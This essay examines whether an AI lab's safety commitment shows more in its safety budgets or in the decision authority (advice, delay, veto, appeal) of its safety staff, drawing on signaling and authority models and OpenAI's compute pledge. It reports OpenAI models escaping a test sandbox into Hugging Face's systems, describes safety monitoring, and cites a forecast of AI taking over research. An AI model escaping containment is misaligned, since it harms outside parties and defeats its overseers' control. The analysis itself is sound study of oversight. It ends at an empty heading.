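# Decision authority of safety staff and safety budgets as evidence of an AI lab's commitment

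## Safety teams, safety budgets and the question of commitment

A few companies, known in the field as labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among these labs, and all three employ safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do.

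When outsiders ask whether an AI lab takes the dangers of its products seriously, the lab tends to cite the number of researchers, the amount of money and the share of its computing power it devotes to safety. Critics, including former employees, think outsiders should instead ask who holds decision authority, the power to determine whether, when and on what conditions the lab trains, uses or releases a model. A safety researcher with a large budget may have no such authority. Both sides are arguing about the lab's commitment, which here means its willingness to give up revenue, speed or competitive position for safety when they conflict.

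### What safety staff do before a launch

To make a model, engineers first train a neural network on an enormous amount of text until it predicts text well. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error and earns rewards for the outcomes its trainers want. The lab's own employees usually work with the model before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety work that follows these stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that it should not be able to reach beyond. During internal use, they watch it closely and test whether it behaves as its developers intend. Once it is on the market, they guard against misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model itself, on a much larger scale.

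Decision authority has to cover training and internal use as well as release, because models can cause damage before launch. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code, as Constantin (2026) recounted in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Authority over release alone would not have prevented this. OpenAI has moved some way towards the view that training needs checks too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The ideal is a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls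 this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Zico Kolter's court testimony in May 2026, which Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge's live coverage of the trial. Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board that oversees model releases. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

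Kolter divided those people into several groups. The alignment team helps to train models in ways that "align with human values". The model policy team develops the model spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Without it, a tester would have trouble saying what counts as a failure. The safety systems team runs evaluations, which test what a model can do and which requests it will carry out, and builds guardrails, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The preparedness team deals with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy defining levels of dangerous capability and the precautions for each. Other teams focus on investigations.

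These groups' findings go into a release review, the internal procedure for examining the safety evidence on a model before the lab may launch it. Labs differ in who conducts the review and in what safety staff can do if they disagree with the result.

### Money, people and chips

A safety budget is the money, headcount and compute that a lab has promised or given to safety work. The money pays for salaries and outside testers, among other things. Compute is processing power, mostly on specialised chips, that a lab uses to train, test and run its models.

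Headcount measures the number of people in a structure that keeps changing, even if it looks like the easiest part to check. Kolter's 200 is large compared with the 50 or so people who made up the entire organisation in 2017, according to the testimony of OpenAI's Josh Achiam at the same trial. But Kolter also had to speak about two safety groups that OpenAI had already dissolved, the superalignment and AGI readiness teams, and said that other teams now do some of their research. The structure changed again two months later. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's chief research officer told staff the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, while Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving.

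In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) writes that under both accounts, senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. Constantin adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more. If so, an outsider comparing headcounts from June and August could find them identical and miss the change.

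Compute is often the scarce part of a safety budget. A lab with fresh capital can enlarge its safety payroll within months, but it cannot get chips as quickly, because few manufacturers make the advanced ones, data centres take a long time to build, and labs reserve capacity well ahead. The amount of compute available in any given week is therefore more or less fixed, and safety researchers compete for it with engineers training the next model and customers paying to use the current one. Safety researchers also need a lot of it, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the direct way to find out is to test it on the large one.

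After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. In August 2026 it said the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. The company said it would not pass this expense on to customers. This figure is separate from the 20% of its compute that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023. If the monitoring and the monitored work use the same chips, a cluster that used to complete six training runs in a given period would now complete five.

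OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained the change and announced a slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Very little of that would show up in a safety budget, because a lab that pauses mostly loses time. Somebody must also have the power to impose the pause.

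### Advising, delaying, vetoing and appealing

Writers on AI labs often say that a safety team "signs off" on a model or that a lab has a safety "gate", but these phrases can refer to very different powers. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model on a Thursday, and on the Monday before, an evaluator discovers that the model will guide a novice through breaking into a hospital's computer network.

If the safety team can only advise, it reports its finding and recommends a fix. The chief executive weighs the advice against whatever else is at stake and may launch anyway without breaking any rule. The team has no further power, so whether its advice has any effect depends on how much the chief executive trusts the team.

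A power to delay lets the safety team hold back a launch, either for a fixed period or until the lab has met some condition. An open-ended delay comes close to a veto if the safety team judges when the condition has been met, but it may be very short if the product team does. The power is also weaker if the team can only request a delay rather than impose one. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI gave the SSC, alongside the full board, "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed", whereas Kolter, in remarks that Fortune (2025) published, spoke of an ability to "request delays of model releases". Read literally, Kolter's phrase describes something nearer to advice, since somebody has to grant a request, although a request from a board committee is presumably harder to turn down than a memo from an evaluator.

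A safety team with a veto can block a launch, and those who want the launch cannot override the decision. The team in the example could then cancel Thursday's launch. The chief executive could argue, offer more engineers or propose a narrower release, but could not release the model until the team agreed. The drawback is that the veto still holds when the team is wrong. If the team misreads a test, it can keep a useful and harmless product off the market, and its managers will have no quick remedy.

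The power to appeal to the board does not stop a launch by itself. An evaluator or the head of the safety team can take a disagreement past management to the directors, who can overrule the chief executive, but the launch goes ahead unless they act before the launch date. The value of an appeal therefore depends on the board's authority, how quickly it acts and how well it understands the technical question. It also depends on what happens afterwards to the person who appealed, because staff who expect to lose their jobs over an appeal are unlikely to make one, even if company policy allows it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives pressed OpenAI over safety researchers it had fired and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

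A lab can mix these arrangements. It might let safety staff advise on every launch, delay the ones that cross a defined threshold, and appeal to the board about the rest.

### Why outsiders want evidence of commitment

Much safety work requires no sacrifice. Customers dislike a chatbot that leaks their files or insults them, so a lab that cared only about sales would still pay people to prevent both. Such work is little evidence of commitment. A lab's decisions are more informative when the safer choice would mean giving up something it wants, such as a quarter's revenue or its lead over a competitor.

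OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026 looks like such a case. Besides the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had internal test results from 7 August on an unreleased model, Astra, and could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. It gave up training time while Anthropic was saying that it had no need to slow down itself. This may show commitment, but the pause also came after the breach had become public, when carrying on unchanged would have hurt the company too. To choose between these readings, an outsider needs to know who inside OpenAI argued for the pause and who could have refused it.

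Commitment also does not guarantee safety. A lab may be willing to lose money and still misjudge which model is dangerous, and a careless lab may be lucky for years. Outsiders care about commitment because they cannot measure the danger directly. When the New York City Council held a hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell it how big the risk is, according to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. A legislator who cannot get an estimate of the risk has to ask what the company would do if it turned out to be large. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman were unwilling to rely on OpenAI's word and wanted the company to keep its pause in place until independent oversight exists.

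Employees have their own reasons to ask whether a lab is committed to safety. They decide where to work, and many of them see only a small part of the decisions their research is supposed to inform. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, told a Senate subcommittee that he resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he also gave a reason to settle the question soon. He estimated a chance of about 50% that AI systems will take over the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. The humans in charge would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on explanations the AIs wrote. On that view, a lab's intentions will be harder for outsiders to check later than they are now.

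Members of the public have the weakest position, since they bear part of the risk but have no access to the lab. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. The same worry arose in the Musk trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as being over whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring in a pilot. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

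Most people will have to judge a lab's commitment from less evidence. Imagine two labs of similar size with similar models. One employs 300 safety researchers and gives them plenty of compute. They test every model thoroughly and send a report to the chief executive, who alone decides whether to release it. The other employs a dozen, who have only enough compute for some of the tests they want to run, but the lab cannot release a model without their consent. An outsider who knows only this has to say which lab is more likely to hold back a profitable model when something is wrong with it.

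## What a budget or a veto can tell an outsider

Most critics of the labs would see more commitment in a lab whose dozen safety researchers can refuse a launch than in one with a large safety research staff and no veto, because a veto is used mainly when the safe choice is expensive. A large research staff can work for years without affecting a single release. It can publish good papers about small experimental models while a product team launches the large ones on schedule.

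In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, describes the discussions in which the company drafted its Preparedness Framework. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model that it knew to be at the "Critical" level of risk, and a senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine wanting to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release High or Critical models unless the company could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made that promise, and Saunders gives it some credit, but he was still uncomfortable about who would judge whether the risk had been reduced enough. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that assesses risk, would make a recommendation, but the chief executive would make the decision and could override the group.

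*The Office With No Veto*, a newsletter article from Roko's Basilisk, extends the complaint to safety offices in general. Appointing a safety chief reassures regulators, recruits and the public whether or not the chief can block anything. Because prevented harm does not appear on a balance sheet, executives who need to save money can take away the office's power without a visible loss.

### What the money buys

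According to TechRadar's *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that companies need to invest as much in safety research as in improving performance. Few labs would find that easy, but an outsider could check it, at least in principle, because money and chips can be counted and compared with the lab's figures from last year or with a competitor's. An outsider can't measure a safety team's authority in the same way.

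Safety research also needs resources, whoever makes the decisions. Discovering that a model will help a novice break into a hospital's network takes testers, chips and time, and nobody can refuse to launch the model on those grounds until that work is done. Some safety work never leads to a confrontation. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, there is a reasonable chance that a small number of people inside AI companies will be an important source of risk reduction by installing techniques that demand little of the company. They would hardly need a veto, since managers have little reason to resist a measure that demands so little. But the essay's author has become less keen on this route and now puts relatively more hope in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

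Redwood Research also uses "safety budget" more broadly than the labs do, to mean how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety. At the high end, this includes not deploying a model. Under that definition, a cancelled launch counts toward the safety budget, so much of the disagreement over whether budgets or authority are better evidence goes away. Some disagreement remains because a lab can have a large safety budget in the narrower sense and still keep every launch date.

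### Why a signal has to cost something

Economists have a theory of when an action reveals something that an observer cannot see. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked it out for employers, who have to hire people before they know how productive those people are. In the paper's numerical example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and costs the more productive workers, who find studying easier, only y/2. Education in this example does not make anyone more productive.

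Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he would get without studying, so he doesn't study. A more productive worker does, because she ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Only the more productive workers study, which confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are worth more. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would have this effect. If education cost both groups the same, however, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

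Outsiders can't directly observe a lab's commitment to safety. A careless lab can pay for safety research about as easily as a careful one, and it may get some of the money back in better products, so this spending is weak evidence of commitment. For example, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, also co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Salib (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that this technique gets credit for making language models useful in chat form.

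A delay better distinguishes a committed lab from a careless one. A month off the market may lose both labs the same revenue, but only the committed lab values the lower chance of hurting people that it gets in exchange. Macmillan's textbook chapter *16.4 Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* explains that a signal separates types of sender only if its net benefit differs between them.

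Employees can send costly signals too. Salib, a law professor, counted the board's power to dismiss the chief executive and the pledge of 20% of compute as steps OpenAI took to show that it was acting responsibly, but he gave more weight to the resignations of Leike and other safety staff in 2024. In his view, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for someone who believed AI was dangerous to work on the problem, so those who left gave up a great deal. Their resignations are good evidence that they had lost faith in the company, but weaker evidence that they were right to, since they could have been sincere and still misjudged it.

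In Spence's job market, the employer eventually finds out how productive each worker is and corrects any mistaken belief before the next round of hiring. Outsiders rarely get such a correction about a lab, so an empty signal can mislead them for years. On the other hand, Spence assumed that job applicants appear too seldom to build a reputation for honest signalling. There are only a few labs and they make announcements all the time, which gives them some reason to keep their word even when a particular promise is easy to make.

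The timing of the cost matters as well. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, studied signals between states and distinguished four kinds of cost:

- Sunk costs: the sender has already paid them, whatever happens next.
- Installment costs: the sender will pay them in the future.
- Tied-hands costs: the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays at once but can recover the money by keeping its word.

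A lab that announces a safety budget is promising future installments. Quek observes that a sender may fail to pay installments in full, in which case it also needs a way to tie its hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds of cost to AI in 2023. It classed tools that account for chip use in data centres as an installment cost, large investments in testing facilities as a sunk cost, and public commitments to test models as a way of tying hands. By the same reasoning, compute that safety researchers have already used is a sunk cost, so an outsider need not wonder whether the lab will provide it.

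A company can usually rewrite a promise it made to bind itself, and the consequence is mostly embarrassment. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The problem remains whether or not she is right about Anthropic's motives.

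A veto works as a signal much as a warranty does. The maker of a reliable washing machine expects few claims, so a warranty costs it little. A lab that intends to follow its safety staff's advice gives up little by letting them refuse a launch, while a lab that expects to overrule them gives up a lot. Granting the veto can therefore be evidence of commitment before anyone has used it, but only if the lab cannot quietly take it back. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) models firms in which the boss cannot give formal authority away at all, and subordinates decide only for as long as the boss wants to keep a reputation for not interfering. A veto that a chief executive can revoke fits this description. A veto is stronger evidence if it is written into a charter or a law that the chief executive cannot change alone.

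### An example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how much each kind of evidence might move an outsider. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is committed to safety, and the lab then announces a large safety budget. Suppose also that 80% of committed labs would do this, and that 50% of uncommitted labs would too, because it helps them with recruits and regulators. Out of 100 such labs, 40 of the 50 committed ones and 25 of the 50 uncommitted ones would announce a budget. Since 40 of those 65 labs are committed, the outsider should now put the chance of commitment at about 62%.

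Suppose the outsider learns instead that the lab held back a profitable model over a safety problem, at real cost, and that 40% of committed labs and 5% of uncommitted ones have such a delay on record. That gives 20 committed labs and 2.5 uncommitted ones, so the chance that this lab is committed rises to 89%. A costly delay is much better evidence than the budget because uncommitted labs hardly ever have one, even though most committed labs in this example don't have one either.

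If the outsider knows of no costly delay, the chance that the lab is committed falls to 39%, since outsiders know of no such delay at 60% of committed labs and 95% of uncommitted ones. The table shows some variations.

| What the outsider learns | Probability if committed | Probability if not | Resulting chance of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large budget announced | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Budget announced and verified as delivered | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |
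| Budget announced but not delivered | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Costly delay | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Cheap delay | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Delay forced from outside | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| No known costly delay | 0.6 | 0.95 | 39% |

Checking whether the money arrived makes a large difference. The 62% for an announced budget is an average over labs that deliver the money, which score 78%, and labs that do not, which score 25%, slightly below the 29% for a lab that announced nothing. A skilled auditor with access to the accounts could therefore make a budget nearly as strong a piece of evidence as a delay.

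Delays vary just as much. A lab that postpones a model that wasn't ready anyway sacrifices nothing, so the outsider should barely react. If a government orders the delay, committed and uncommitted labs both comply, so the chance that the lab is committed doesn't change. According to Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 at the US government's request, which would put that episode near the 50% row. Claude Mythos Preview is harder to place. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic gave up sales to the public, but selected partners still got the model, and word that a product is too powerful to sell freely may benefit its maker.

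The 89% also depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of uncommitted labs would delay. More of them might, for instance because they fear lawsuits or have just had an embarrassing accident. If 20% did, the same delay would raise the chance that the lab is committed only to 67%.

Perhaps the most common situation is a lab with a large announced budget and no known costly delay. If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise unrelated, they almost exactly cancel out in this example, and the outsider's estimate returns to about 50%.

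### The veto that nobody has used

The 39% for a lab with no known delay is a weighted average of two cases, because the outsider doesn't know whether the lab found no serious problem or found one and launched anyway. Suppose that half of all labs, committed or not, find a serious problem shortly before a launch, and that committed labs then delay 80% of the time and uncommitted labs 10% of the time. These assumptions reproduce the 40% and 5% above. An outsider who learns that no serious problem came up should keep the estimate that the lab is committed at 50%, because the lab never had to choose whether to delay. An outsider who learns that the lab found a serious problem and launched anyway should lower the estimate to 18%.

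Fortune reported that Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's SSC had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has stopped several models or none.

Even a complete record of refusals would leave doubt about whether a safety team's veto has any force, because a veto can go unused for two reasons that look identical from outside. The team may approve whatever it is given, or engineers may expect it to refuse a model with a certain flaw and so fix the flaw first or never propose the launch. Economists who try to measure authority inside companies face the same problem. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but warn that the count must be corrected for self-censorship by subordinates who know that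 their favourite project will not go through.

To tell a strong veto from a weak one when neither has been used, an outsider would need to see what happens before the formal decision: early drafts of launch plans, the faults testers found, and whether anyone changed the model as a result. A strong veto should have visible effects at that stage even if its holder never says no.

### How a committee can hold a veto and decide nothing

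Aghion and Tirole also explain how a veto loses its force. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss has formal authority and a subordinate proposes projects. In an AI lab, the boss could be a board committee and the subordinate could be the managers who want to launch. The projects could be different ways of releasing a model, such as immediately, in a month, or with its hacking abilities removed.

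At the start all the projects look alike to both sides. One would be best for the committee and one would be best for the managers, and these may or may not be the same. Each side also faces at least one project that would be very bad for it. Doing nothing is worth zero to everyone. The committee's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where the symbols have these meanings:

- B is the value to the committee of its own preferred project.
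- E is the probability that the committee becomes informed, which in the model means that it learns the value of every project. With probability 1 − E it learns nothing.
- e is the corresponding probability for the managers.
- α measures shared interests. If the managers' favourite project goes ahead, the committee gets αB on average. α is greater than 0 and at most 1, and at 1 the managers' favourite is as good for the committee as its own.
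- g(E) is what it costs the committee, in time and effort, to become informed with probability E. Each further step towards certainty costs more than the one before. (Aghion and Tirole write this as g with a subscript P, for "principal", their word for the boss.)

The first term covers the cases in which the committee is informed, picks the project it likes best and receives B. In the remaining cases the committee is uninformed. If the managers are informed, which happens with probability e, they propose their favourite project, the committee approves it, and the committee receives αB on average. If neither side is informed, no project goes ahead and the payoff is zero.

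An uninformed committee approves the managers' proposal because its alternatives are worse. Refusing yields zero, and choosing a different project blindly risks picking a very bad one. The managers' proposal is worth αB on average, which is more than zero as long as the two sides' interests overlap at all. The managers therefore hold real authority, although the committee keeps all its formal rights.

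Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 100, α is 0.6, e is 0.9, and the committee is informed only one time in five, so E is 0.2. Its payoff before the cost of information is 20 + 43.2 = 63.2. It makes its own choice in 20% of cases and approves the managers' choice in 72%. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to propose anything. If the committee raises E to 0.8, its payoff before that cost rises to 90.8, and the managers' choice prevails in only 18% of cases. The committee knows more under the same charter, and how much it knows depends on staff, testers and access to the model, the sort of thing a budget pays for. A committee with no staff of its own would have trouble getting E much above 0.2.

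Aghion and Tirole also show that a committee gains less from checking when it trusts the managers more and thinks they are better informed. Each percentage point added to E is worth 0.46 to the committee before costs when α is 0.6, but only 0.19 when α is 0.9. A committee that trusts management will therefore investigate less, and not necessarily out of laziness. This is dangerous if the trust is misplaced, because investigating is the committee's best way to find that out.

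Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that the managers' favourite project never leaves the committee worse off than doing nothing would, but a badly flawed AI model could easily do so. In a footnote, they consider a case in which one of the plausible projects would seriously harm the boss. If the subordinate has evidence that the boss can verify, an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until she has seen evidence that rules out the harmful project. A demand for a safety case works on the same principle. A board committee that could not test an AI model itself could still give its veto some force by insisting on such evidence, but only if management can provide evidence that the committee is able to check.

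One can also apply the model with the roles reversed, so that the chief executive has the formal authority and safety staff are the informed subordinates. A busy chief executive who trusts them will then mostly do as they suggest. On this reading, OpenAI's SAG could have considerable real authority without a veto, and Saunders would be wrong to infer weakness from the written rule alone. The model fits imperfectly, because a chief executive also hears from product managers, who know things that safety staff do not and want the opposite decision.

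### Objections to a staff veto

People who agree that somebody should be able to stop a launch may still not want safety staff to have the final word. A safety team that approves a harmful model may permanently damage its reputation, whereas few people will ever learn that it blocked a harmless one. Even honest and competent staff could therefore lean towards refusal. Redwood Research mentions a related complaint, that staff at AI companies often find safety researchers' suggestions impractical.

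OpenAI has used the argument about over-caution to defend itself. It held back GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of malicious use, but later saw this as part of an approach that treats present systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". In the same statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI instead defends "iterative deployment", in which it releases each system, learns from how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. If OpenAI is right, vetoing a model's release also prevents people from learning what is wrong with it.

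David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports and resigned in autumn 2026, disagrees. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his objection that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. The two sides differ mainly on how large the next mistake will be. Over-caution is the worse error only as long as mistakes stay small enough to learn from and no single failure could do irreparable damage.

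Accountability is a problem for any veto holder. Saunders worries about chief executives, but one of his principles is "Don't give power to people or structures that can't be held accountable." A safety team that nobody could overrule or dismiss would also violate this principle. He doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, and wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision. This points more towards outsiders or an independent board than towards safety staff. A milder proposal, published by Brookings, would give AI workers formal bodies like the works councils found in some countries. Workers would use these bodies to advise executives, and could insist on technical safeguards or on consulting the people a product affects.

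A veto may even reduce what its holder knows. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ widely from the boss's does better to keep quiet, because anything he reveals helps the boss learn enough to overrule him. He would not have this reason to keep quiet if the boss couldn't overrule him. Product engineers who see the safety team as an opponent might likewise stop mentioning odd results early, when they would be easiest to fix.

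If safety staff hold a veto, engineers might stop looking for problems because they assume safety is somebody else's job. Aghion and Tirole's work suggests that the effect depends on the task. Closer checking makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement. But interference from above discourages people from looking for good ideas, because the boss may discard whatever they find. By analogy, a veto should make engineers less likely to skip a required test, but it could also make them less eager to invent a safer design.

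According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, and thinks that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Rushing can also weaken a veto. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with less time checks a subordinate's proposal less thoroughly and is more likely to approve it. A lab that cuts the time between the final test report and the launch from three weeks to three days therefore weakens the veto holder, even if it doesn't change the written policy.

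## The 20% compute pledge and who allocated the chips

The best-known safety budget in AI never arrived, according to people who worked under it. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and they gave themselves four years. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised that during this period it would devote to the problem 20% of the compute it had "secured to date".

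The plan relied more on chips than on people. Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team had about 20 members and would probably not pass a hundred before the deadline. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, then run it on a huge scale to do most of the work. When Filan asked why OpenAI chose 20% rather than 5% or 80%, Leike said the figure had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that people would have doubted OpenAI could honour a much larger one and still train leading models.

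### What 20% could mean

Leike told both Filan and Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that "compute secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered. It was much less clear how fast the company would hand over the 20%. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

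To see how much this matters, suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| Almost everything in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | about 1 |

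OpenAI disbanded the team in mid-May 2024. Under the most generous reading of the pledge, it should have given the team about twenty times as much compute by then as under the back-loaded reading.

Back-loading the compute is defensible as a research plan. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale yet, and that the team would need the most compute at the end, once the automated researcher was working. But a company that reads its promise this way can deliver almost nothing for three years without breaking it. The four years end in July 2027, so on that reading OpenAI still hasn't missed its deadline.

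The pledge also shrank relative to the company's total compute, because it was a share of a fixed amount. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, measured by the electrical power the data centres can draw. If the pledge was 20% of the 2023 total, it came to 0.04 gigawatts, which is under 7% of the 2024 total and about 2% of the 2025 total.

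Even these figures overstate the pledge's share of OpenAI's compute, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, counting hardware improvements. At that rate, compute fixed at 20% of the initial total falls to 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. The starting figure of 0.2 gigawatts is approximate, because it describes the end of 2023, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes, whereas the pledge dates from July and included chips on order.

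When Wiblin asked about the shrinking share, Leike said people should compare the pledge with earlier investment in alignment, not with OpenAI's spending on making its models more capable. By that standard it was a very large increase. That comparison is reasonable for judging how much research will get done. An outsider who wants to know what the company will give up for safety has more reason to care about the share, because a fast-growing company can keep a fixed promise with a smaller share of its compute the longer it waits. If OpenAI had delivered nothing by December 2026, it could still supply the 20 units in the table by July 2027 with less than 4% of the capacity it had at the end of 2025. It may already have supplied them through the work of other teams.

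Few people read the pledge this narrowly at the time. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which seems to include chips the company hadn't yet bought.

### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget it reassessed every quarter. Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team got its chips through this ordinary budget and received far less than the pledge implied. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

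A researcher with a promising idea early in a quarter therefore had to persuade executives to release extra chips or wait for the next budget. A four-year project has only sixteen quarters, so each wait used up a noticeable part of the schedule. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

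The executives had an obvious reason to refuse. Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue tracks its available compute, and puts annualised revenue in 2023 at $2 billion, on 0.2 gigawatts. At that rate, the pledged 0.04 gigawatts corresponds to about $400 million a year. This estimate is crude, because many of those chips trained models and earned nothing directly. Still, an executive could see customers waiting for capacity, while the benefits of aligning superintelligence were years away.

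According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its chips. He never returned to work after joining the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, although he didn't formally leave until the following May. Leike could still cite the public pledge, but it seems to have given him little leverage. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Zvi objects in *OpenAI #16* that the promise had been OpenAI's own idea. Leike had also said in 2023 that OpenAI chose 20% partly because it was realistic. Either the executives who controlled the chips had never agreed to the figure, or they had changed their minds.

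Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five backed Leike's account and said that compute became harder to get after the board crisis. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both could be true if a poor allocation became worse. If the shortage followed Sutskever's departure, OpenAI's promise depended on one man's standing. If it came earlier, even a cofounder who was chief scientist and sat on the board couldn't get the company to deliver, which is a stronger reason to doubt such promises.

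### How good the evidence is

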